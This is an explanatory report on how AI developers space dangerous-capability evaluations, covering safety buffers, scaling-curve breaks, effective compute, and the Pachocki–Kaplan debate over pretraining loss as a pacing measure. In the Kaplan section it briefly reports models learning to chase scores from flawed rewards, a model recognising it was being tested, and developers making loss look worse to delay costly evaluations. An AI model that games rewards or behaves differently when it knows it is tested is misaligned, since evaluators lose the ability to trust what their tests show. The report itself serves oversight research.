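# Setting evaluation intervals for dangerous capabilities when scaling curves may bend

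## What an evaluation interval has to guarantee

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as substantially helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable models run full rounds of these tests at intervals. Between rounds they keep training stronger models, relying on a forecast that none will become dangerous before the next round. The evaluation interval is the growth in computing power, or the time, that a company allows between two full rounds, and setting it means deciding how far to trust the forecast.

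### What the tests measure

The most direct way to test whether a chatbot helps people build a pathogen would be to have volunteers try, which no company will do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual alternative. Evaluators start from an unacceptable outcome, work out a strategy by which a model or its user could cause it, and design a harmless proxy task that a model could complete if it could carry out the strategy. For a bioweapon, the proxy might be answering more than half of a set of related questions correctly. For a model that earns money and copies itself across the internet, it might be opening an account on an online marketplace for small jobs.

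Success on the proxy task shows that the model has the skill, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because better prompting, tools or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) might have produced a success. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in an evaluation and what it could do with such improvements. Clymer and colleagues therefore want evaluators to fine-tune a model on the proxy task before concluding that it lacks the capability.

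A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Most published safety policies contain such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls them critical capability levels and defines each as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. These thresholds describe what could happen in the world, and it is hard to turn one into a test score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause harm with a bioweapon, and says it takes an enormous amount of threat modelling to decide what "meaningfully" covers.

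Developers therefore also set an alert threshold in advance, a lower test result which signals that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next evaluation. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer, which developers usually express as a multiple of computing power.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a model inside the buffer. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older version of Google's cybersecurity test, but none of the 13 in the newer version from end to end. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro before it, it met the alert threshold, and Google judged that neither model had reached the capability threshold. The judgement took longer for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google could not at first rule out that this model had reached the capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but later analysis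 established that it had not.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that developers should agree on thresholds when they design an evaluation rather than debate them once the results are in. Google is less strict and allows itself to update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

### Why the tests come at intervals

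A full round takes people and time. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives typical durations. Comparing a new model with an older one on mostly automated benchmarks takes days. Testing whether a model removes a specific obstacle to an attack, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, takes a few days to a couple of weeks when the model is near a threshold, and longer if the first findings raise questions. The most realistic method simulates long stretches of an attack, for instance by giving novices a sequence of laboratory steps with and without a model's help. The Forum calls these studies extremely resource intensive and doubts that developers can run them on every model.

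Testing early in training can also mislead, because a half-trained model that has had no fine-tuning may do badly on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with what the finished model will be able to do. Some developers instead track easily measured indicators during training and run a fuller assessment when one of them jumps. These indicators help developers decide when to look more closely, but they cannot replace the full round of testing, because nobody can yet reliably translate a rise on a benchmark into real-world capability.

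### Compute, scaling curves and breaks

Developers measure the distance between evaluation rounds in compute because capability has tended to grow with it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Better algorithms and data can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, so developers also use effective compute, which adjusts training compute for these improvements. Two models with equal effective compute should be equally capable. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, a training run that uses it has twice the effective compute of a run with the same number of operations that doesn't.

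A scaling curve is the fitted relation between an input, such as compute, and a model's loss or test score. The loss is usually the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error, before any fine-tuning, in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) of text it did not see in training. Some sources give the exponential of this loss, called perplexity.

Suppose three models use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 4.00, 3.20 and 2.56. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.8. On ordinary axes, these points form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. When both axes are logarithmic, the three points lie on a straight line, and a relation with this property is called a power law. Extending the line gives a forecast loss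 of 2.05 at 1,000 units and 1.64 at 10,000.

A break is a point at which the slope of a scaling curve changes, gradually or sharply. If the slope steepens just after 100 units, so that each tenfold increase in compute now multiplies the loss by 0.7, the loss is 1.79 at 1,000 units and 1.25 at 10,000, where the line had predicted 1.64. The break could not have been detected from the first three points, which fit the old line perfectly. The error also grows with the extrapolation distance, which is the compute of the model in the forecast divided by the compute of the largest model in the fit. That distance is 10 for the forecast at 1,000 units and 100 for the one at 10,000. To learn how large such errors have been in practice, researchers run backtests, in which they fit a curve only to smaller or earlier models and compare its forecast with the results of larger or later ones.

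Only an upward turn in capability can make the interval too long. If the curve flattens instead, models turn out weaker than forecast and the developer has run some tests earlier than it had to.

### The guarantee, and a way for it to fail

The evaluation interval has to be short enough that, if a model is below the alert threshold now, no model the company trains will cross the capability threshold before the next results are in and the safeguards are ready.

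Testing every model just before release would not be enough. It might be enough against criminals with few resources, who can do little until a model is released. But a well-equipped adversary could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, during training, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that a model able to act on its own could take unexpected actions even inside the company. For these risks, it matters when a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold, even if the model is never released.

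In an invented example, a test has an alert threshold of 40 points and a capability threshold of 60. Scores have risen by 10 points with every doubling of effective compute, and the company doubles its effective compute every four months. The 20-point buffer therefore covers a fourfold increase in effective compute, which takes eight months. Published policies have named factors of two, four and six. The company runs a full round of evaluations every four months, then needs half a month to get the results and another three months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case the policy permits, a model scores just under 40 in one round and triggers the alert only in the next. Safeguards would then be in place seven and a half months after the first round, two weeks before the model reaches 60 if the trend holds.

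Now let the slope triple two months after the test.

| Month | Forecast score | Score with a break | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | just under 40 | just under 40 | The model passes the test |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | The slope rises from 10 to 30 points per doubling |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | The next round begins |
| 4.5 | 51 | 64 | Results arrive and work on safeguards starts |
| 7.5 | 59 | 86 | Safeguards are ready |
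| 8 | 60 | 90 | The forecast date of the crossing |

The company passed its test at month 0 honestly, with a correct measurement and the alert threshold its policy had set. But the model crosses the capability threshold on the day the next round begins, and the company then has a model above that threshold without the safeguards for three and a half months. Halting development when the results arrive would keep the score at 64, but the safeguards would not be ready any sooner.

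### What Barnett and Thiergart found underneath

The example assumes that the buffer exists and that a score of 40 reliably comes before a score of 60. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine what would have to be true for that. They reconstruct the procedure from the companies' safety plans. Evaluators ask how future models could cause harm and which precursor capabilities would appear before the dangerous ones, then design proxy tasks for the precursors. If a model ever succeeds, the company stops development or deployment until it has taken precautions. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines a precursor as a smaller component that a model needs before it can gain a more advanced capability.

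Barnett and Thiergart identify seven assumptions in this procedure. Several concern the quality of the work: that evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats, the proxy tasks are valid, elicitation is adequate, and the forecasts are accurate. The others concern how the interval is structured.

A precursor has to be necessary, meaning that a model cannot gain the dangerous capability without gaining the precursor first. A model will very probably write simple programs before it writes complicated code with a hidden back door, but for most capabilities nobody has a method for showing that one must come before another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists it as unclear whether precursors always precede dangerous capabilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is far more optimistic about early warning in general, but it also says that most capabilities of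 concern have no known precursor.

The gap in compute between the precursor and the dangerous capability also has to be wide enough, and the evaluations frequent enough, for at least one evaluation to fall within the gap. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to predict the gap's size. A small increase in scale might take a model from having few of the precursors to having all of them, or a common cause might produce the precursor and the dangerous capability together.

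Finally, evaluators have to track every input that raises capability, including architecture, data quality and training methods. Barnett and Thiergart think this one may be feasible if developers have to report honestly. Tracking these inputs matters particularly for breaks, because if a developer plots scores against raw compute while its algorithms start to improve faster, the curve will bend upward even though the relation between effective compute and capability hasn't changed.

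The companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), illustrates the intended case, in which a test finds the precursor in time, and two failures. In the first failure, evaluations are too infrequent. The gap is smaller than expected, and the dangerous capability arrives before the next scheduled round, as in the timeline above. A shorter interval or a wider buffer can fix this. In the second, the dangerous capability emerges without the expected precursor, so there is no warning period and even daily tests for the precursor would not help.

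*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) replies to Barnett and Thiergart that policymakers can treat test results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. Barnett and Thiergart also recommend conservative red lines, but they deny that anyone knows how conservative those lines need to be. They want regulators to halt development where a company cannot justify its assumptions.

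Their argument is strong against anyone who treats the buffer as proven. But they measure no gaps, so we learn little from it about how often a buffer of a given size would fail. They also point out that forecasters of dangerous capabilities have no track record and may get few model generations to build one. Backtests on harmless capabilities can supply part of the missing record, but this requires the further assumption that dangerous capabilities scale similarly.

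### Test, forecast and pace

People who disagree about evaluation intervals often fail to separate how good the test is, how good the forecast is and how fast development moves. The hypothetical company can get into trouble because of any one of these, even if the other two are fine.

If its evaluators had missed a technique that would have raised the score at month 0 from 40 to 60, the model would already have been over the threshold on the day it passed, and shortening the interval would only have repeated the mistake. Elicitation gaps of this size do occur. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of a class of software vulnerabilities. With new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. *The Singapore Consensus on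 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. A developer can lower the alert threshold to allow for the elicitation gap, but this requires an estimate of the gap's size, which a scaling curve cannot provide.

The forecast can be wrong even when the test is accurate. In the timeline, the test at month 0 was perfect and the slope changed afterwards, so better elicitation would have produced the same score and the same false reassurance.

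The pace of development can also change while the test and the curve stay the same. If the company doubles its effective compute every two months instead of every four, the model still reaches 60 after two doublings, as forecast, but this now happens at month 4, the same date as with the break. Spacing the rounds by compute helps somewhat, because the next round then begins at month 2. But evaluators and engineers need as much time as before, so the results come in at month 2.5 and the safeguards at month 5.5, six weeks after the model reaches 60.

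Published trends seldom separate pace (how fast developers add compute) from slope (how much capability they get from each doubling of compute). The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, and that success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. These are rates per month or year. A company that saw them accelerate could not tell from them alone whether pace or slope had increased, and it would need to know which before it could correct its interval.

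Google says it may test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests the buffer is no longer adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects to making test frequency depend on noticing jumps in capability, because a jump may already be too large for the company's mitigations by the time the company notices it. In the timeline, the full evaluations reveal the jump at four and a half months, two weeks after the crossing.

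## Choosing the scale on which to space evaluations

The hypothetical company spaced its evaluations by doublings of effective compute. It could instead have used raw training operations, pretraining loss, points on a benchmark index or months, and each choice could have put the next round on a different date. A good scale rises whenever dangerous capability rises, and a developer can know its value early enough to schedule the tests. These requirements conflict because the quantities a developer knows earliest leave out whatever happens to a model after pretraining.

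### Raw training compute

Raw compute is the easiest scale to plan with. Before a run starts, a developer can estimate the number of operations as six times the model's parameters times its training tokens, a common rule of thumb for language models. Outsiders can make a rough estimate from the hardware and the length of the run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use this scale, setting the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on data that Anthropic published in December 2026.

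A count of operations doesn't measure how well the developer used them. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Under a rule that required a new round of evaluations after every fourfold increase in pretraining compute, OpenAI would not have had to test GPT-5.

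### Calculating effective compute

To correct for better algorithms, a developer works out how much compute its old methods would have needed to match the new model. On the invented curve from the previous section, a model with 100 units of compute reaches a loss of 2.56. Suppose the developer then trains a model with improved algorithms on 300 units, and it reaches a loss of 2.05, which would take 1,000 units on the old curve. The new model's effective compute is 1,000 units, ten times its predecessor's. The extra compute accounts for a factor of 3, and the better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 3.3 (1,000 divided by 300).

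These proportions come from an example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). A company uses 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It would have needed 10²⁶ to get the 2026 result with its 2025 algorithms. Davidson made up the numbers but guesses that companies calculate their gains this way.

The developer never ran the old algorithms at 1,000 units. The largest model on the old curve used 100, so the calculation extends that curve by a factor of ten, and a hidden break in that range would make the result wrong. If the old curve would have steepened just after 100 units, as in the earlier example of a break, the old algorithms would have reached 2.05 with only about 420 units. The developer would have overestimated the new model's effective compute by more than a factor of two, and would test too early. If the old curve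 would have flattened, the developer would underestimate effective compute and test too late. Effective compute is therefore partly a forecast, and has the same uncertainty that the safety buffer is supposed to cover.

### Gains that grow with scale

Many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson's example, again with invented numbers, is mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. It might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A developer that tested it only on small models would measure a gain of 1.1 and then train a large model with 3.6 times the effective compute it expected. That would use up almost all of a fourfold safety buffer in one step.

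The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the running example. Suppose the developer first tries its new algorithms at 100 units, the size of the old model, and gets a loss of 2.34. The old algorithms need 250 units to reach that loss, so the gain is a factor of 2.5. Multiplying this by the threefold increase in operations gives a forecast that effective compute will grow by a factor of 7.5, but it grows by a factor of 10.

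The algebra makes the cause plain. Let the old algorithms reach a loss of A × C^(−α) with compute C, and the new ones B × C^(−β). The effective compute E is the amount with which the old algorithms would match the new loss:

E = (A/B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

If the two slopes α and β are equal, E is a fixed multiple of C and the developer can measure the gain at any size. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute. In the example, β/α is about 1.26, so each tripling of raw compute multiplies effective compute by 4, and a model trained on 900 units would have an effective compute of 4,000.

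Davidson asks whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could set off explosive progress on a fixed stock of hardware. The relevant figure for that question is the gain at constant compute, 2.5 in the example. Davidson argues that the usual method overstates this gain only slightly, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. Spacing evaluations instead requires the gain at the size of the next model, so a developer has to measure its new algorithms at several sizes and extrapolate the gain along with the loss.

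### Pretraining loss and Pachocki's case for it

A developer could skip the conversion and space its rounds by loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the fullest case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that AI developers mostly train a predictor on a very large body of text, which amounts to training a compressor, and then harness the intelligence that results, rather than building capabilities one by one. On this view, progress in compression is the main source of surprising new capabilities, so a measure of compression is the natural one for developers to share.

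As a first step, Pachocki published OpenAI's record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, describes it as covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of held-out data from the company's codebase. The unit is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them yet.

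The best argument for using loss as a scale for evaluations is that a large fall in loss is a reason to look for new skills in general, whereas a test covers only the skills its designers thought of. Loss also doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can measure it before the later and possibly riskier stages of training begin, and can often forecast it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase from much smaller models.

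Pachocki also proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Setting evaluation intervals is a less demanding use of such measurements, since they only have to indicate when a test is due.

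Even for that purpose, loss is an indirect guide. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki concedes: loss is hard to compare between companies, it is far removed from evaluations anyone can act on, it does not capture progress outside pretraining, and its floor is unknown. The second matters most for a developer that wants to know how far it is from a bioweapons threshold. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on the OpenAI chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

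A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models if it is more confident. Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first puts a probability of 60% on the right answer in nine cases and 40% in the tenth, so its average loss is 0.55. The second puts 99% on the right answer in eight cases and 40% in two. It gets one fewer right, but its average loss is only 0.19.

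### GPT-4o, o3 and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Models gain much of their skill at mathematics, programming and long tasks at this stage, and the pretraining loss reflects none of that gain.

OpenAI's models provide the clearest example. GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025) had almost the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table shows them beside the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with confidence intervals in brackets.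 The losses and internal scores are as reported by 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index, Anthropic's version | Index, public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |

The gap is far too large to be noise. On the public index, models gained about 10 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and another 18 between GPT-4o and o3. If OpenAI had spaced its evaluations by loss alone, the step to o3 would have looked negligible, and GPT-4.5, which is weaker than o3 but has a better base model, would have looked like the bigger advance. Anthropic's figures have the same pattern, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

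Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much the loss scale missed. Between those two models, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, a gain of 22 points would have required the loss to fall by about 0.06, more than twice as much as it did. Two models are too few to establish a reliable conversion between loss and index points, but the step that the loss scale missed was clearly not small.

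Effective compute has the same defect if a developer calculates it from loss, since GPT-4o and o3 would then look nearly equal. It would be better to replace the loss in the calculation with a score measured after all training, and estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach that score. Adding the operations used in reinforcement learning to the total doesn't solve the problem, because each one may add more or less capability than an operation used in pretraining.

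Inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers, also complicates the choice of scale. Models such as o1 and o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they tend to do better when they can write more. OpenAI states that this reasoning does not reduce perplexity. Developers usually plot scores against inference compute on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor, such as ten. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that o1's improvement is hard to distinguish from brute force on such a chart.

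A finished model's capabilities vary with how much inference compute the user gives it. A user who applies a hundred times more compute per question than the evaluators did may get a skill the evaluators never saw, even though the developer's training compute hasn't changed. Evaluators therefore have to fix the amount of inference compute for each round and set it generously.

### A combined capability index

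The Epoch Capabilities Index reflects both of these inputs, provided that evaluators test models in the form people use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the index with item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method places models and benchmarks on one scale. In its simplest form, each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because benchmarks overlap, Epoch AI can compare two models that have few tests in common.

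The index sped up before 2026, but OpenAI's loss series did not. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of its data as over the previous two. It notes that the change, in April 2024, roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Over much the same period, Mowshowitz observes, OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster, but the index did not speed up to match. A company that converted one scale into the other at a fixed rate would have been wrong in both periods.

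The main weakness of an index is that it comes late. A developer can choose a model's compute before training and read its loss during pretraining, but can only get an index score once the model is largely finished, when it may already be above a capability threshold. The score also depends on who runs the tests. Anthropic measured Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Anthropic's version of the index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Because the index combines hundreds of tests into one overall figure, it could also hide a sharp jump in a single area such as virology.

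Forecasters have combined these scales. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts AI agents' scores on particular tasks, either directly from compute or release date, or by first predicting a general measure of capability and then using that to predict the score. The two-step method suits evaluation planning well because a developer can start with a quantity it knows in advance and use it to predict the one it is worried about.

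### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered Pachocki on 4 December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and Kaplan's evidence includes the figures for GPT-4o and o3.

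The second is that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists some of the ways Kaplan gives: changing how the learning rate decays at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. None of these need harm the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To look weaker on a capability index, a developer would have to release a worse product or lie about its results. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model trained never to output the letter "Z", which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. They think auditors would catch crude tricks like that, but that it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company changes its tokenizer or training objective for ordinary reasons.

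Kaplan's third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Kaplan considers this more dangerous, since a single flawed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, Kaplan cites four Claude models that went through post-training together. In automated audits, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, had a misalignment score of 3.19, and the score fell with each larger model, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is thin because it covers only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour.

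These objections carry different weight when applied to the timing of evaluations. The first applies in full, because a schedule that depends on loss alone will miss a model like o3. The second is weaker, though a company could still postpone a costly round by reporting a worse loss. The third hardly applies, because a due date for an evaluation doesn't stop anyone from pretraining a larger model.

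Larsen and colleagues, who favour a perplexity limit despite its gaps, raise a problem that also affects evaluation intervals. A company that holds off on larger training runs may keep discovering better algorithms without using them. When it then puts them all into one model, effective compute jumps by the accumulated gain, which may exceed the safety buffer.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems right for scheduling evaluations. A developer can use effective compute to plan its evaluation rounds, and bring the next one forward if either the loss or the index has moved further than planned.

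### Comparing losses between companies

OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. These numbers can't be used to tell which model is better. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

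Part of the problem is that loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total error of 2,600. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 2.0. If the second's cuts it into 1,700, its loss per token is 1.53, because the same error is spread over more tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to a naive common limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the effect.

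The choice of text also matters, because code is more predictable than conversation and a model can improve faster on one than on the other. OpenAI's held-out set comes from its own codebase, so it is probably a better guide to programming than to biology. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset for all companies.

A company that only wants to space its own evaluations does not need a shared dataset, but it does need a consistent series of measurements. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and also mentions that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. An uncorrected tokenizer change would look like a break in the scaling curve.

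### Growth rates and calendar time

Calendar time is the simplest scale, and outsiders can check it without seeing company secrets. Evaluators and security engineers also work in calendar time, so a developer that spaces evaluations by compute eventually has to convert to months.

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g^(t/12) in t months. Setting this equal to a multiple m and solving for t gives

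months = 12 ln(m) / ln(g)

The hypothetical company doubled its effective compute every four months, so g is 8 and the formula gives eight months for a fourfold increase, as before.

The growth rate g is the product of growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold. Both figures probably include some gains that depended on growing compute, for the reason given above. Growth in training compute per model is harder to estimate because some leading models now use less than their predecessors.

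Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, making a ninefold "effective scaleup". Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as getting two years' worth of progress in one, which in this example means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. Neither number is a measurement. The table shows how many months it takes at each growth rate to reach the multiples of two, four and six that have appeared in published policies.

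| Growth per year (g) | Assumption | Twofold | Fourfold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Algorithms sixfold, compute flat | 4.6 | 9.3 | 12.0 |
| 9 | Anthropic's baseline illustration | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 18 | Algorithms sixfold, compute threefold | 2.9 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| 81 | Twice the rate of Anthropic's baseline | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a moderate error in g causes only a moderate error in the interval. Doubling g from 9 to 18 shortens a fourfold interval by about a quarter, while doubling the rate of progress, which squares g, cuts it in half. A moderate error can still matter. In the worst case, the hypothetical company needed seven and a half months from one round of tests until its safeguards were ready. A fourfold buffer lasts about two days longer than that if growth is ninefold, but runs out more than seven weeks too soon if growth is eighteenfold.

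A developer that fixes its evaluation interval in months has to re-estimate g at every round. A developer that fixes the interval in compute still needs to cap the number of months between evaluations, because users and engineers keep finding better prompts and tools for models that have already finished training.

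## Fitting smooth and broken power laws

After choosing a scale, a developer needs a curve that turns the size of a planned training run into a forecast. It picks a formula with unknown constants and adjusts them until the curve passes close to the developer's finished runs. The forecast can include a break only if the formula allows one.

### The power law with a floor

The straight line through the invented losses of 4.00, 3.20 and 2.56 would carry the loss all the way down to zero. No real model can get there, because text is partly unpredictable, so researchers usually add a floor:

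L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A is the part of the loss above the floor when C is 1, and the exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. On logarithmic axes, L − E falls along a straight line with slope −α. The invented curve has E = 0, A = 4 and α = 0.097, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.097), or about 0.8.

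A more detailed version replaces compute with the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and gives each its own power law: L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. This version comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues and is usually called the Chinchilla form. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular form.

According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), the floor is the hardest constant to estimate. Only runs with many parameters, a lot of data and long training come near it, and those runs are the most expensive. In one published dataset that Bryant and Liu refitted, repeat runs of the same configuration differed in loss by a median of 0.027. Suppose the third loss on the invented curve is higher by about that much, 2.59 instead of 2.56. The curve through the three points then has a floor of 0.63 and reaches a loss of 1.64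 at about 28,000 units of compute instead of 10,000. If the floor is really zero, the developer will reach that loss with about a third of the compute it expected to need.

According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), uncertainty about the exponent α widens the range of the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs. If α is off by 0.005, the predicted loss above the floor is off by about 1.2% for every factor of ten between the middle of the data and the forecast.

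### Forecasting a score by way of the loss

A developer sets its alert threshold as a test score, so it also has to get from loss to score. A score can't fall much below what guessing would earn or rise above the maximum, so the usual choice is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

S = g + R / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

S is the score and g is the score from guessing. R is the difference between g and the highest score a model can reach, m is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the score rises. A developer can also use the logarithm of compute instead of the loss, with the sign of k reversed.

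*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional forecast as a chain of two formulas. A power law predicts loss from compute, and a sigmoid predicts score from loss. Together they have seven constants to estimate.

The chain magnifies errors wherever the sigmoid is steep. Differentiating the formula gives the change in score for a small change in loss:

dS/dL = −k × (S − g) × (g + R − S) / R

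The curve's slope is close to zero near the bottom and top of the score range and steepest halfway up, where its size is kR/4. Suppose a hypothetical multiple-choice test has four options, so the chance score g is 25 and the range above chance R is 75, and the curve has its midpoint m at a loss of 1.90 and a steepness k of 10. At a loss of 1.90, the predicted score changes by 187.5 points per unit of loss, so an error of 0.027 in the loss moves it by 5 points. At a loss of 2.40, the same error moves it by about a tenth of a point.

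An error in the exponent α affects both the predicted loss and the score computed from it. If α is off by a small amount δ, the predicted loss is off by about (L − E) × ln(r) × δ, where r is the forecast model's compute divided by the compute in the middle of the data. For the invented curve at 1,000 units, L − E is 2.05 and r is 100. If δ is 0.005, the loss is off by 0.047, or about 2%. The sigmoid's slope at that point is 112 points per unit of loss, so the forecast score of 39 is off by about 5 points, or 14%.

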